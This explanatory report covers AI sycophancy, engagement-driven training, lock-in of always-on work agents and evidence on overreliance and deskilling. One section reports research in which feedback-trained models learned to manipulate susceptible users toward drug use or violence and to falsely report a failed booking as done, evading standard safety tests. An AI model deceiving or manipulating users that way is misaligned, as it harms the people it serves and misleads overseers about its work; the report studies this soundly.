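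*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), cites four employees on the A/B test. It compared several candidates, and people preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back daily when using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI gave the performance figures more weight than this warning.

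OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behavior problems block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early test phase and better notice of small updates. In its first explanation, OpenAI had said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help if the company asked people a month later whether ChatGPT's advice had worked out, but if it only counted who was still using ChatGPT, it would be rewarding retention again.

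The rollback didn't end the problem, because it restored a version from late March that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also considered too sycophantic. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year. An update that lasted a few days can't have caused all of them, and the cases don't show how often sycophancy caused a crisis.

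In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and which some users found cold. By October, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, in a message that linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end. Fortune (2026) reported that users protested when OpenAI set February 13, 2026, as the date for retiring GPT-4o, though only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day. A company that reduces flattery may therefore have to disappoint some of its most attached customers.

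### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what could happen if developers trained on such ratings much more aggressively (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained small open models, while other language models played the users and gave the feedback. Within a few rounds of training, an initially safe model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who responded well to encouragement.

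In a therapy-like setting, the model learned to give harmful encouragement even when only 2% of the simulated users were willing to reward it. It learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this behavior.

The setting most relevant to AI agents was a booking service. The booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. The assistant learned to say the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the assistant began talking people out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In the therapy-like setting, mixing in ordinary safety training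 did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

These results show that rating-based training can produce targeted deception, at least when the ratings reward it. The researchers designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, so the results do not measure how often real users reward such behavior. The models were also small, even by 2024 standards.

Later work with real users found milder changes. In Meta's experiment, Han and colleagues mainly found a cheerier tone and too many goodbyes. But they looked for changes mostly by reading examples and measuring sentiment, and those methods could easily miss behavior aimed at one user in fifty.

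*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examined the scoring step on its own. For questions that contained a user's misconception, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. A reward model can therefore introduce a preference for agreement even if the company does not target engagement.

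### How much flattery people want

Training on user approval encourages sycophancy if users approve of sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters in 51% of cases on average.

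They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in such a dispute and read a reply that either supported or faulted them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

After the live conversation, people with the supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but the flattery influenced them just as much as the others.

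"Dependence" in the title means something weaker than in Helen's case. Cheng and colleagues measured trust and a stated intention to return after one session. They didn't test whether anyone came back or had trouble managing without the chatbot. They also compared it only with one that expressed disapproval of what people had done, not with a neutral version, so participants may have been avoiding criticism as much as seeking praise.

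In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked about 1,500 American adults to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then got no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also slightly less keen to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

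The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than having no chatbot. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected it to drive people apart. It probably didn't because even slanted advice contained useful facts, and people partly allowed for the slant. The extra-sycophantic version brought people together less, but didn't push them apart.

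The two studies are compatible if approval rises with flattery up to a point and then falls. Cheng's supportive chatbot was about as affirming as commercial models, and people preferred it to a disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann started near the commercial level and increased the flattery, and people liked the result less. If approval does follow this pattern, training on it would tend to push a model toward the level of flattery users like best, but no further.

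The GPT-4o episode suggests that companies can still make an assistant more agreeable than users like. Users in the A/B tests liked a version that many others found absurd within days. The level of agreeableness people like best probably also varies by person and subject, since someone describing a fight with her sister may want more support than someone choosing an investment.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. So competition doesn't seem to be making sycophancy steadily worse, but it hasn't eliminated it either.

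That comparison used only each model's first reply. Newer benchmarks examine harder conditions. *SPINE* (2026) tests sustained pressure from a user over many turns, and *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines personal agents that carry sycophancy from one task to the next. If Helen wrongly insisted that a reliable customer always paid late, an agent might agree, save the claim, and write the customer a harsher reminder every month. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

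### What companies have trained or selected for

The published cases involve three practices that people tend to lump together as "optimizing for engagement".

| Practice | What the company does | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Training for engagement | Rewards answers likely to keep people using the product | Meta's social chat characters |
| Training for approval | Rewards answers likely to get a good rating | OpenAI's April 2025 update and Meta's experiment with hearts |
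| Selecting versions by retention | Tests finished versions and favors the one people return to | OpenAI's choice of HH, according to employees |

Meta has openly described training for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Most of the reward came from paid raters, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Models that predicted whether a user would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up helped choose training examples. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new versions increased use in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in a measure of how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them.

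The remaining version shows how this can fail. On samples of user conversations, the reward model scored its replies higher than its predecessor's about 71% of the time, an unusually high rate, but active users engaged with it 2.9% less. The model had become better at earning high reward scores than at holding people's attention. Nie and colleagues afterwards treated a rate above 65% as a warning.

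Choosing which version to release by user retention can have a similar effect, even if nobody rewards usage during training. Suppose a company trains eight versions of an assistant that are equally accurate but happen to differ in how much they flatter. If flattery brings people back, the most flattering version will tend to win the A/B test, and the company then builds the next eight from it. Each round changes the model less than direct training could, because the company can choose only among the versions it has made, but the changes can add up over several releases. Managers can also overrule the test, as OpenAI's could have done with HH.

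No public source so far reports that Microsoft, or any company supplying a model for Scout, trained a model on how much people used the agent. The leaked plan measured success by daily use and retention. Microsoft could use those figures to choose between versions of Scout, but nothing published shows that it has.

Training a work agent on user approval would be risky, for the reason the booking experiment revealed. The user of an always-on agent mostly sees its reports, not its work. If Scout told Helen that all the reminders had gone out, she would probably give it a thumbs-up whether or not they had. It would be better to base the reward on a check of the outbox.

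## How an always-on work agent becomes hard to give up

An always-on agent can become hard to give up even if it doesn't flatter its users or take much of their time. Suppose Helen looks at Scout for 40 minutes a day in her first month, while she is setting it up. A year later, it runs 25 recurring jobs for her, and she looks at it for 15 minutes a day. She spends less time on it because it does more without her, which is also why she would struggle if her employer took it away.

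### How reliance builds up

Helen's reliance on Scout starts with its access to her email, calendar, chats and files. In what Microsoft calls heartbeat mode, Scout repeats a standing instruction, such as sorting the inbox, as often as every 15 minutes during the hours she chooses. At this stage she could disconnect it and lose very little.

A rival agent would need similar access. One way to get it is through Work IQ, the Microsoft software that searches and interprets a company's emails, meetings, chats and files for Copilot and other agents. Since June 16, customers have had to pay Microsoft when a third-party agent reads their data this way, Foley reported. Barry says Work IQ's interfaces run twice as fast as the traditional ones, so a rival that avoided the charge might be slower. Microsoft also charges for retrieval in its own Cowork tasks, so it isn't singling out rivals.

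Scout then builds up a memory, saving preferences, decisions and background as Helen works, without waiting for her to ask. In Microsoft's feature on the Scout team, Werner explained that he had modeled this on human memory, so that details the agent uses repeatedly stick and the rest fade. He and Shahine had a good reason to want an agent that forgets. Shahine had once told ChatGPT his children's ages, and a year later it still had the old ones. But the design also means that after a year, Scout's memory holds mostly the details it uses in Helen's daily work, and a new agent would need to learn those same details.

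Copilot, which now includes Scout's successor, also learns things that people never deliberately taught it. Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026) describes an October update that lets the paid version learn from Teams chats, Outlook emails and transcripts, with the setting on by default. In November Microsoft announced that Copilot would also learn how people work in Word, Excel and other programs. The announcement, *The End of Starting Over* (2026), says people waste valuable time explaining their role and preferences to AI assistants. Memory does spare people that work, but Helen would have to do it all again if she switched to a rival.

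Helen next writes a skill that sets the tone of her reminders, then a recurring workflow that checks every Monday for invoices more than 30 days overdue. *Copilot Autopilot is coming…* (Quickenden, 2026) describes this change as a move from prompting AI to delegating work to it, and then to "giving AI ongoing responsibilities". Once Scout is responsible for a task, Helen no longer has to remember that it needs doing.

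Her colleagues adjust too. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) shows that when someone mentions an Autopilot in Teams, it can draft a document or book a call for the whole group. Suppose six salespeople at Helen's firm get used to asking her Autopilot whether a customer has paid before they take a new order. If she replaced it, they would all have to change how they work. She might not know they relied on it until one of them accepted an order from a customer three months behind on payments.

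By this point the manual routine has lapsed. Before Scout, Helen kept a list of who owed what, set aside Friday mornings for phone calls, and had a colleague who covered her vacations. Now the list is a year out of date, Friday mornings are full of meetings, and the colleague has never seen the new system. Helen may be as good at her job as ever, but the firm has lost the arrangements that let her do it without an agent.

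Laura Stash, the iTech executive vice president whom Barry interviewed, worried about this stage. She argued that people come to take always-on agents for granted and then forget them, while organizations adapt around them without fully understanding what they do. She gave no examples, and few firms have had such agents long enough to provide any. Her account is plausible, though, because people tend to notice a tool they have to open each morning but can easily forget an automation that has worked for a year.

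Zbyněk Sopuch objected that habitual use puts more data at risk, and his data security firm, Safetica, stands to gain if businesses take that seriously. He thinks Work IQ adds to the exposure because it maps who talks to whom, how decisions move and who has what expertise. But the exposure depends more on what an always-on agent can reach and how many jobs it runs than on how habitually people use it. The agent can go through Helen's mail every 15 minutes whether or not she has opened the agent that week.

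### The cost of moving to a rival

Whether Helen is locked in depends on how much better a rival would have to be before she moved. She will stay with Scout as long as:

*g* × *T* < *n* × *h* + *k*

Here *g* is the extra time the rival would save her each week compared with Scout, and *T* is the number of weeks over which she counts that gain. The other side is the time she would need to switch, which is *h* hours to rebuild each of *n* workflows plus *k* hours to teach the rival her customers and preferences.

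All the numbers in this example are invented. Each workflow takes 40 minutes to rebuild, and Helen counts the gain over one working year of 46 weeks. She would also spend half an hour a day correcting the rival until it had learned as much about her work as Scout has. That would take four working days if she had used Scout for a month, ten after six months and twenty after a year, because Scout would have learned more by then.

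| Time using Scout | Minutes a day looking at it | Workflows | Hours to rebuild them | Hours to teach context | Total cost of moving | Extra time a rival must save per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 hours | 5 minutes |
| 6 months | 25 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 13 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 year | 15 | 25 | 16.7 | 10 | 26.7 hours | 35 minutes |

In Helen's first month with Scout, it is clearly worth switching to a rival that would save her half an hour more each week. After a year it isn't, because she would spend 26.7 hours on the switch to gain 23. If the six salespeople each needed an hour to get used to the new agent, the rival would have to save her 43 minutes more each week than Scout does.

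This gives Microsoft room to raise its price. If an hour of Helen's time costs her firm $30, moving to a rival costs about $800. Microsoft could therefore charge up to $800 more over the year than an equally good rival before the firm would save money by leaving.

The result depends heavily on how far ahead people plan. Over three years, the rival would need to save Helen only 12 minutes a week. But agents are changing so quickly that she can't safely assume she'll still be using the same one in three years.

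AI could also greatly reduce the work of moving to a rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents will be able to carry out a migration from start to finish, so lock-in that consists only of this labor will disappear. That leaves context that customers can't export and other people's unwillingness to move. Suppose a rival rebuilt Helen's workflows itself and she spent five minutes checking each one. Moving would take her about 12 hours instead of 26.7, including ten to teach it her context. If she could bring Scout's memory along and cut the teaching to two hours, moving would take about 4 hours, much as it would have in her first month.

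Memory therefore matters more as the other parts of switching assistants get easier. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that an AI's memory of its users raises switching costs and helps leading firms keep their customers, and that giving users the right to move their data would weaken this effect. In the economic model in *Beyond Provenance* (2026), being able to move a memory matters more than legally owning it, and no one in the market has enough reason to make it portable. Both papers are theoretical, so they explain how lock-in could arise but don't show how common it is.

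### What people can take with them

Helen can easily move some of what she has built in Scout, but Microsoft doesn't document a way to transfer a whole agent to another tool based on OpenClaw.

| What Helen has built up | Where it is | How she could get it out |
|---|---|---|
| Custom skills | Text files on her computer | Copy the files |
| Automations | Her computer | Microsoft explains how to import them from GitHub, but not how to export them |
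| Scout's memory | Her OneDrive | She can view and delete memories, but Microsoft's user guide has no export step |
| Copilot's saved memories | A hidden folder in her mailbox | An administrator can search for and export them |

The skills are the easiest to move because they are ordinary written instructions, which another agent could probably follow. A skill that relied on Work IQ or another Microsoft tool would need some rewriting. Each automation consists of a written instruction and a trigger, so Helen could copy out all 25 by hand if she had to.

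It is less clear whether users could move Scout's memory to another agent. A Guide to Cloud, a third-party guide, lists a memory export setting that is on by default and describes it as useful for backing up a user's history. It advises employers to turn the setting off where staff could use it to take sensitive information out of the company. Microsoft also says in its Scout FAQ that it accepts portability requests, in line with its privacy standards. Neither source establishes that another agent could interpret the resulting file.

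Users can download Copilot's memory of their messages through their profile card, according to *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, a copy of a Microsoft notice posted by the IT company itelio. To delete one of these memories, they have to delete the email or message it came from. Copilot's other memories are easier to remove, but deletion may not be final. Since October, employers have been able to keep earlier versions of memories that staff edit or delete, for use in legal requests and internal reviews, according to *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory* (Asböck, 2026). Helen's employer could therefore end up with a better record of what Copilot knew about her than she could take to a new agent.

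OpenClaw would be an obvious alternative to Scout, since people can run it on their own machines with a choice of models. But Quickenden noted in November that the version for businesses was still early software meant for internal pilots. It would also lack the Microsoft identity and security controls that persuaded many IT departments to consider Scout.

Leaving Microsoft's office software would take much more work. In May, the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, opened an investigation into Microsoft products including Windows, Word, Excel, Teams and Copilot. It is examining whether bundling, poor compatibility with other products and default settings limit customers' choices. In October, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal label for companies with entrenched power in a digital market. The proposal is not a finding that Microsoft has trapped anyone.

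### What happened when people lost a chatbot

The limited evidence on losing AI tools at work is fairly reassuring. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 36,000 users of the programming site GitHub during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. Experienced developers were about as productive as before, with minor slowdowns in simple tasks such as debugging. Less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT.

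The study probably understates the effect of losing the tool, because the ban was short, some of the developers may never have used ChatGPT, and others may have got around the block. *Beyond Code* (2025) also emphasizes the short period in describing the study. But the result is consistent with the experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks and their working hours didn't change detectably.

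Neither result applies easily to an always-on agent. A programmer who loses ChatGPT halfway through fixing a bug still knows which bug she was fixing and can look up the answer elsewhere. If Scout stopped tonight, Helen would first have to work out what it had been doing, and she might discover some of its jobs only when a customer complained that they hadn't been done.

### Measuring dependence

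Minutes of use are the wrong measure of how hard an agent like this is to give up. Helen's minutes fall by more than half, while the effort it would take her to leave rises almost sevenfold.

Microsoft wouldn't see the problem in the figures it collects either. It evaluates Scout on task completion, response quality, user ratings and safety. For Autopilot, administrators can see adoption, spending, session trends and the most active groups.

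The most direct test of dependence is to switch the agent off for a few weeks for randomly chosen teams and measure how long they take to recover. Suppose Helen sent 40 payment reminders a week before she had Scout and 60 a week with it. After the switch-off she sends 15 in the first week, 25 in the second and 40 in the third. The drop from 60 to 40 is just the loss of a useful tool. Her dependence is the time she takes to get back to 40, and in the first two weeks she sends 40 fewer reminders than she would have at her old rate.

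Few managers would agree to this at the end of a financial quarter. A milder test is to turn off Copilot's personalization. Topedia Blog found that Copilot then still used work data in its answers but not its saved memories, so comparing answers with the feature on and off would show roughly how much the memory adds. According to Microsoft, turning it off doesn't erase saved memories, and Copilot keeps details from past chats for another 30 days, so a two-week trial should do no lasting damage.

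To test for lock-in, the firm could transfer one employee's Scout memory and workflows to another agent and count the hours until it did the job as well as Scout. If nobody can work out how to export them, that also indicates lock-in.

### Earned dependence and engineered lock-in

A defender of Scout could fairly point out that all useful infrastructure creates dependence. Helen's firm couldn't chase invoices without electricity or email, and nobody accuses the power company of causing an addiction. Stash, who wanted customers to manage their dependence on Microsoft, advised them to review how they classify data and to tighten permissions. This would limit the damage an agent could do but wouldn't make the agent easier to give up.

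The comparison with infrastructure is a good one, but it doesn't entirely favor Microsoft. Businesses can live with their dependence on electricity partly because, in many places, they can change supplier without rewiring the building, so they depend much less on any one company than on power itself.

Microsoft has earned Helen's dependence if she would still choose Scout even if switching took no effort. If she stays only because of the 26.7 hours, she is locked in, though not necessarily because anyone planned it. Some of that time is due to features that help her, such as Scout's memory of her customers. A supplier engineers lock-in when it makes or keeps switching difficult in ways that don't help the user, for instance by withholding an export feature it could easily provide.

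On this test, Scout's design is mixed. Scout lets users keep their skills in plain text files, which a company determined to trap them would hardly do. The lack of a documented way to export automations looks worse, but the documentation is for an early release, and the feature may be unfinished. Helen's employer might also stand in her way. It has good reason to stop her from leaving with a file full of customers' details, even if that file would save her weeks of work with a new agent.

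The skills and tools in the leaked plan could produce either kind of dependence. Microsoft could remove much of the doubt by letting customers export their automations and memory in a format other OpenClaw tools can read. Shahine and Werner could still have their daily users if Scout remained the better agent.

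## What reliance on an assistant does to skill and judgement

A firm can rebuild a lapsed routine fairly quickly if its staff still know how to do the work. After a year of relying on Scout, Helen might not know how. She may accept mistakes she would once have caught, which harms her firm straight away. She may also lose some of the skill she needs to do the job or to judge whether Scout has done it well, and that may do no harm until Scout fails. Several experiments show that people learn less when an assistant gives them the answers, but the evidence that experienced workers lose skills they already have is thin and contradictory.

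### Accepting an assistant's mistakes

Appropriate reliance means accepting an assistant's work when it is right and rejecting or correcting it when it is wrong.

| | Helen accepts the draft | Helen rejects or corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Scout is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Scout is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Microsoft researchers warn about both kinds of mistake, since either can make a person and an AI system perform badly together. Causes of overreliance include haste, ignorance of the subject, and automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output instead of checking it.

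Suppose Scout drafts 100 payment reminders and gets 10 of them wrong. If Helen reads carefully and catches half the errors, 5 wrong reminders go out. If she has fallen into the habit of approving drafts with a click and catches only a tenth, 9 go out. In general:

wrong reminders sent = drafts × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

A more accurate assistant makes fewer errors, but its user can also end up catching a smaller share of them. If Microsoft improved Scout so that it made 6 errors in 100 drafts, and Helen went from reading drafts carefully to approving them out of habit as a result, an average of 5.4 wrong reminders would go out, slightly more than before the improvement.

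She would have a sensible reason to relax. If she spends a minute checking each draft and catches half the errors, she finds one every 20 minutes when Scout gets 10 in 100 drafts wrong, and one every 200 minutes when it gets one in 100 wrong. If the firm spends an hour apologizing for each wrong reminder, checking saves time in the first case but not in the second. The danger is that she relaxes about every draft, including the rare one that threatens the firm's biggest customer with legal action.

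Even 9 errors might be an improvement. If Helen used to make 12 mistakes in every 100 reminders she wrote herself, the firm is better off with Scout and a careless reader than it was before.

Survey evidence fits the idea that trust reduces checking. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly for examples of how they had used it. Six of the seven researchers worked at Microsoft and one at Carnegie Mellon University. Participants reported thinking critically in 555 of the 936 examples (59%). They were less likely to report it when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they were more confident in their own.

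The main weakness is that all of this is self-reported. Lee and colleagues didn't check whether the AI's output was right, so they can't say how often people accepted mistakes. People's confidence in the AI may have been justified, in which case thinking less about the output was reasonable. They also point out that someone who uses a draft unedited may have judged it carefully first.

According to Microsoft Research's summary, the survey also suggests that people review output less critically when a task seems unimportant and more thoroughly when it matters. Helen should do the same, provided she can tell which drafts matter. If an agent runs 25 recurring jobs in the background, she may not see the important draft.

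### Learning less with help

Someone who accepts a wrong draft makes a mistake in one piece of work. To find out whether using an assistant also affects people's own abilities, researchers have to test them without it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, some participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for 12 fraction problems. The researchers had given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning and gave participants three more problems. Those who had had access to the AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

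Part of that gap was probably an artifact. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could pass that test by using the AI. In the second experiment they excluded people on the basis of an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping could then have been due to chance. What people had used the AI for seemed to matter more than whether they had it:

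| Group in the second experiment | Problems solved without AI | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI mainly for answers (61% of the AI group) | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification (27%) | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but didn't use it (12%) | 89% | 7% |
| Never had AI | 77% | 7% |

These groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but their members chose how to use the AI, so the people who took the answers may have cared less. Their pay didn't depend on getting anything right, so they had little reason to struggle with a fraction. Fifteen minutes is also too short for anyone to forget how fractions work. More likely, they missed some practice and became less willing to try.

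Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested something closer to on-the-job learning. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used, and gave an assistant based on GPT-4o to a randomly chosen half. On a 27-point quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower than the other group, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap. The assisted programmers weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

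The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers working alone ran into a median of three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the assisted group ran into a median of one. This is a problem for anyone who expects people to supervise AI-written code, because the assisted group fell furthest behind in the skill a supervisor most needs.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted programmers into six patterns of use. Average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 39% in the patterns where people let the AI write or repair the code, and from 65% to 86% in those where they asked for explanations or only asked about concepts. Each pattern had only two to seven people, so the exact figures mean little. The session took about an hour, and participants received a flat fee and had no further use for the library. Both researchers did the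 work at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so they had no obvious commercial motive to find harm.

A larger trial found no such loss. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss by working out from several documents what had gone wrong in a business and proposing a fix. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and by 0.83 among more educated ones, both very large effects.

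Everyone then answered follow-up questions without AI. The assisted participants did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did better by 0.17 standard deviations. Follow-up scores were substantially higher only for people who had used the AI intensively and put sustained effort into the task. People who used it intensively but with little effort still produced good emails, so an employer who saw only the emails couldn't have told the two groups apart.

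Differences between the studies explain some of the apparent contradiction in these results. Cruces and colleagues paid participants according to how well they did, which gave them a reason to concentrate. Their follow-up also asked about the case participants had just worked on, with the AI's explanation still fresh in their minds, whereas Liu and colleagues set new problems. An assistant can help people understand one case without making them better at solving new ones.

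Other studies suggest that work done with AI is a poor guide to what someone can do alone. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment with a board game scored by the number of discs a player holds. Players with AI help finished with 27 discs on average, compared with 22 for players without it, but had no reliable advantage once the help was gone. Yet they rated their unaided play as more successful than the other group rated theirs. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.4 items a minute alone, compared with 3.9 for people who hadn't asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, which would explain some of the difference.

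The effect on skill also depends on the assistant's design. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a high-school mathematics trial in which unrestricted AI help improved students' practice scores but lowered their later scores without AI. A version built to guide students largely avoided the harm. None of these experiments establishes a lasting loss of skill, according to the paper.

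### Whether experts lose skills they already have

Helen had chased invoices for years before Scout arrived, so the more relevant question is whether an expert gets worse at a task when a machine helps. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel.

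*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Across 1,443 examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software's introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The result attracted a lot of attention because the doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

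The study was observational, and other things besides the software changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The later patients were slightly younger, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

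Another figure in the paper makes other explanations, such as a change in the patients, more plausible. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. Budzyń and colleagues consider this consistent with a decline in the doctors' own performance, but it could also be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

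*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study a "contested first signal" and adds that two other measures didn't fall significantly. One was the average number of adenomas found per examination. It did drop by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and narrowly missed significance, so this objection is weaker than it sounds. The better objection is that doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost exactly the same rate as before.

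A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. This is a rougher measure than adenoma detection because it doesn't need laboratory confirmation.

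| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Individually, three of the experienced doctors improved and three declined.

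Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper offers a way to reconcile their results. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. AI might therefore make doctors less attentive while they expect its help, without damaging their underlying skill. If that is right, Helen would be rusty in her first weeks without Scout but would recover.

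The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring about experts. The software didn't improve the experienced doctors' detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been reluctant to use it, in which case they had little chance to become dependent on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

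In both countries, doctors with AI still performed the examination and looked at the screen themselves. Scout takes over whole tasks, so Helen gets no practice at the ones she has handed over. For this reason, Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did. The prediction is reasonable, but none of these trials tested it with an always-on agent.

### Microsoft's own advice on overreliance

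Microsoft has published much advice on this problem. Its summary of research (Microsoft, 2024) warned that overreliance makes it hard for users to find and correct an AI system's mistakes, which weakens the human oversight that companies and governments count on as a safeguard. *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) turned such research into questions that product teams can ask about their own features. It also sets three design goals, which *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) derived from obstacles seen in several studies. One goal is to give users a realistic idea of what the system can and can't do.

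The leaked Scout plan aimed for daily dependence, which doesn't strictly contradict this advice. Helen could depend on Scout every day and still catch its mistakes. But Microsoft says overreliance is more likely when people know little about AI, are unfamiliar with the task or have high trust in AI. The plan targeted office workers who had never heard of OpenClaw, and many of them probably know little about how agents fail. They would also become less familiar with a task the longer Scout did it for them. A team that pursued daily dependence would therefore tend to create the conditions Microsoft's researchers warn about, even if it never wanted anyone to accept a wrong answer.

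Nadella rejected the leaked goal, and nothing published shows whether the Scout team used the framework. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to follow its own advice because, as the 2024 summary points out, people who misjudge what an AI system can do may lose trust in it and abandon the product.

This advice is hard to follow. Microsoft cites Copilot in PowerPoint as an example of good practice because it warns new users that it can make mistakes and reminds them to verify the results. But Microsoft adds that such measures can backfire and that teams should test them on real users. A talk at the Origen workshop on overreliance research concluded that features meant to reduce overreliance often don't work well. In one experiment it described, telling people how accurate a system was didn't help them distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

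Making people wait before they see the AI's answer works better than explaining the answer, according to research that Lee and colleagues cite. This is hard to apply to an always-on agent, whose user isn't waiting for anything. Scout's administrators can require a person to approve sensitive actions, but if Helen approves 40 actions a day and has never had to refuse one, she may soon approve them without reading.

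### When giving up a skill does little harm

People have long handed mental work to tools, and critics have usually worried too much. Lee and colleagues note that Socrates objected to writing and that arithmetic teachers objected to calculators. Most adults have since given up long division, and many have given up reading maps, with little harm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* weighs the few signs of deskilling from AI against a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite. On this view, Helen has no more reason to practice writing reminders by hand than to add up invoices on paper.

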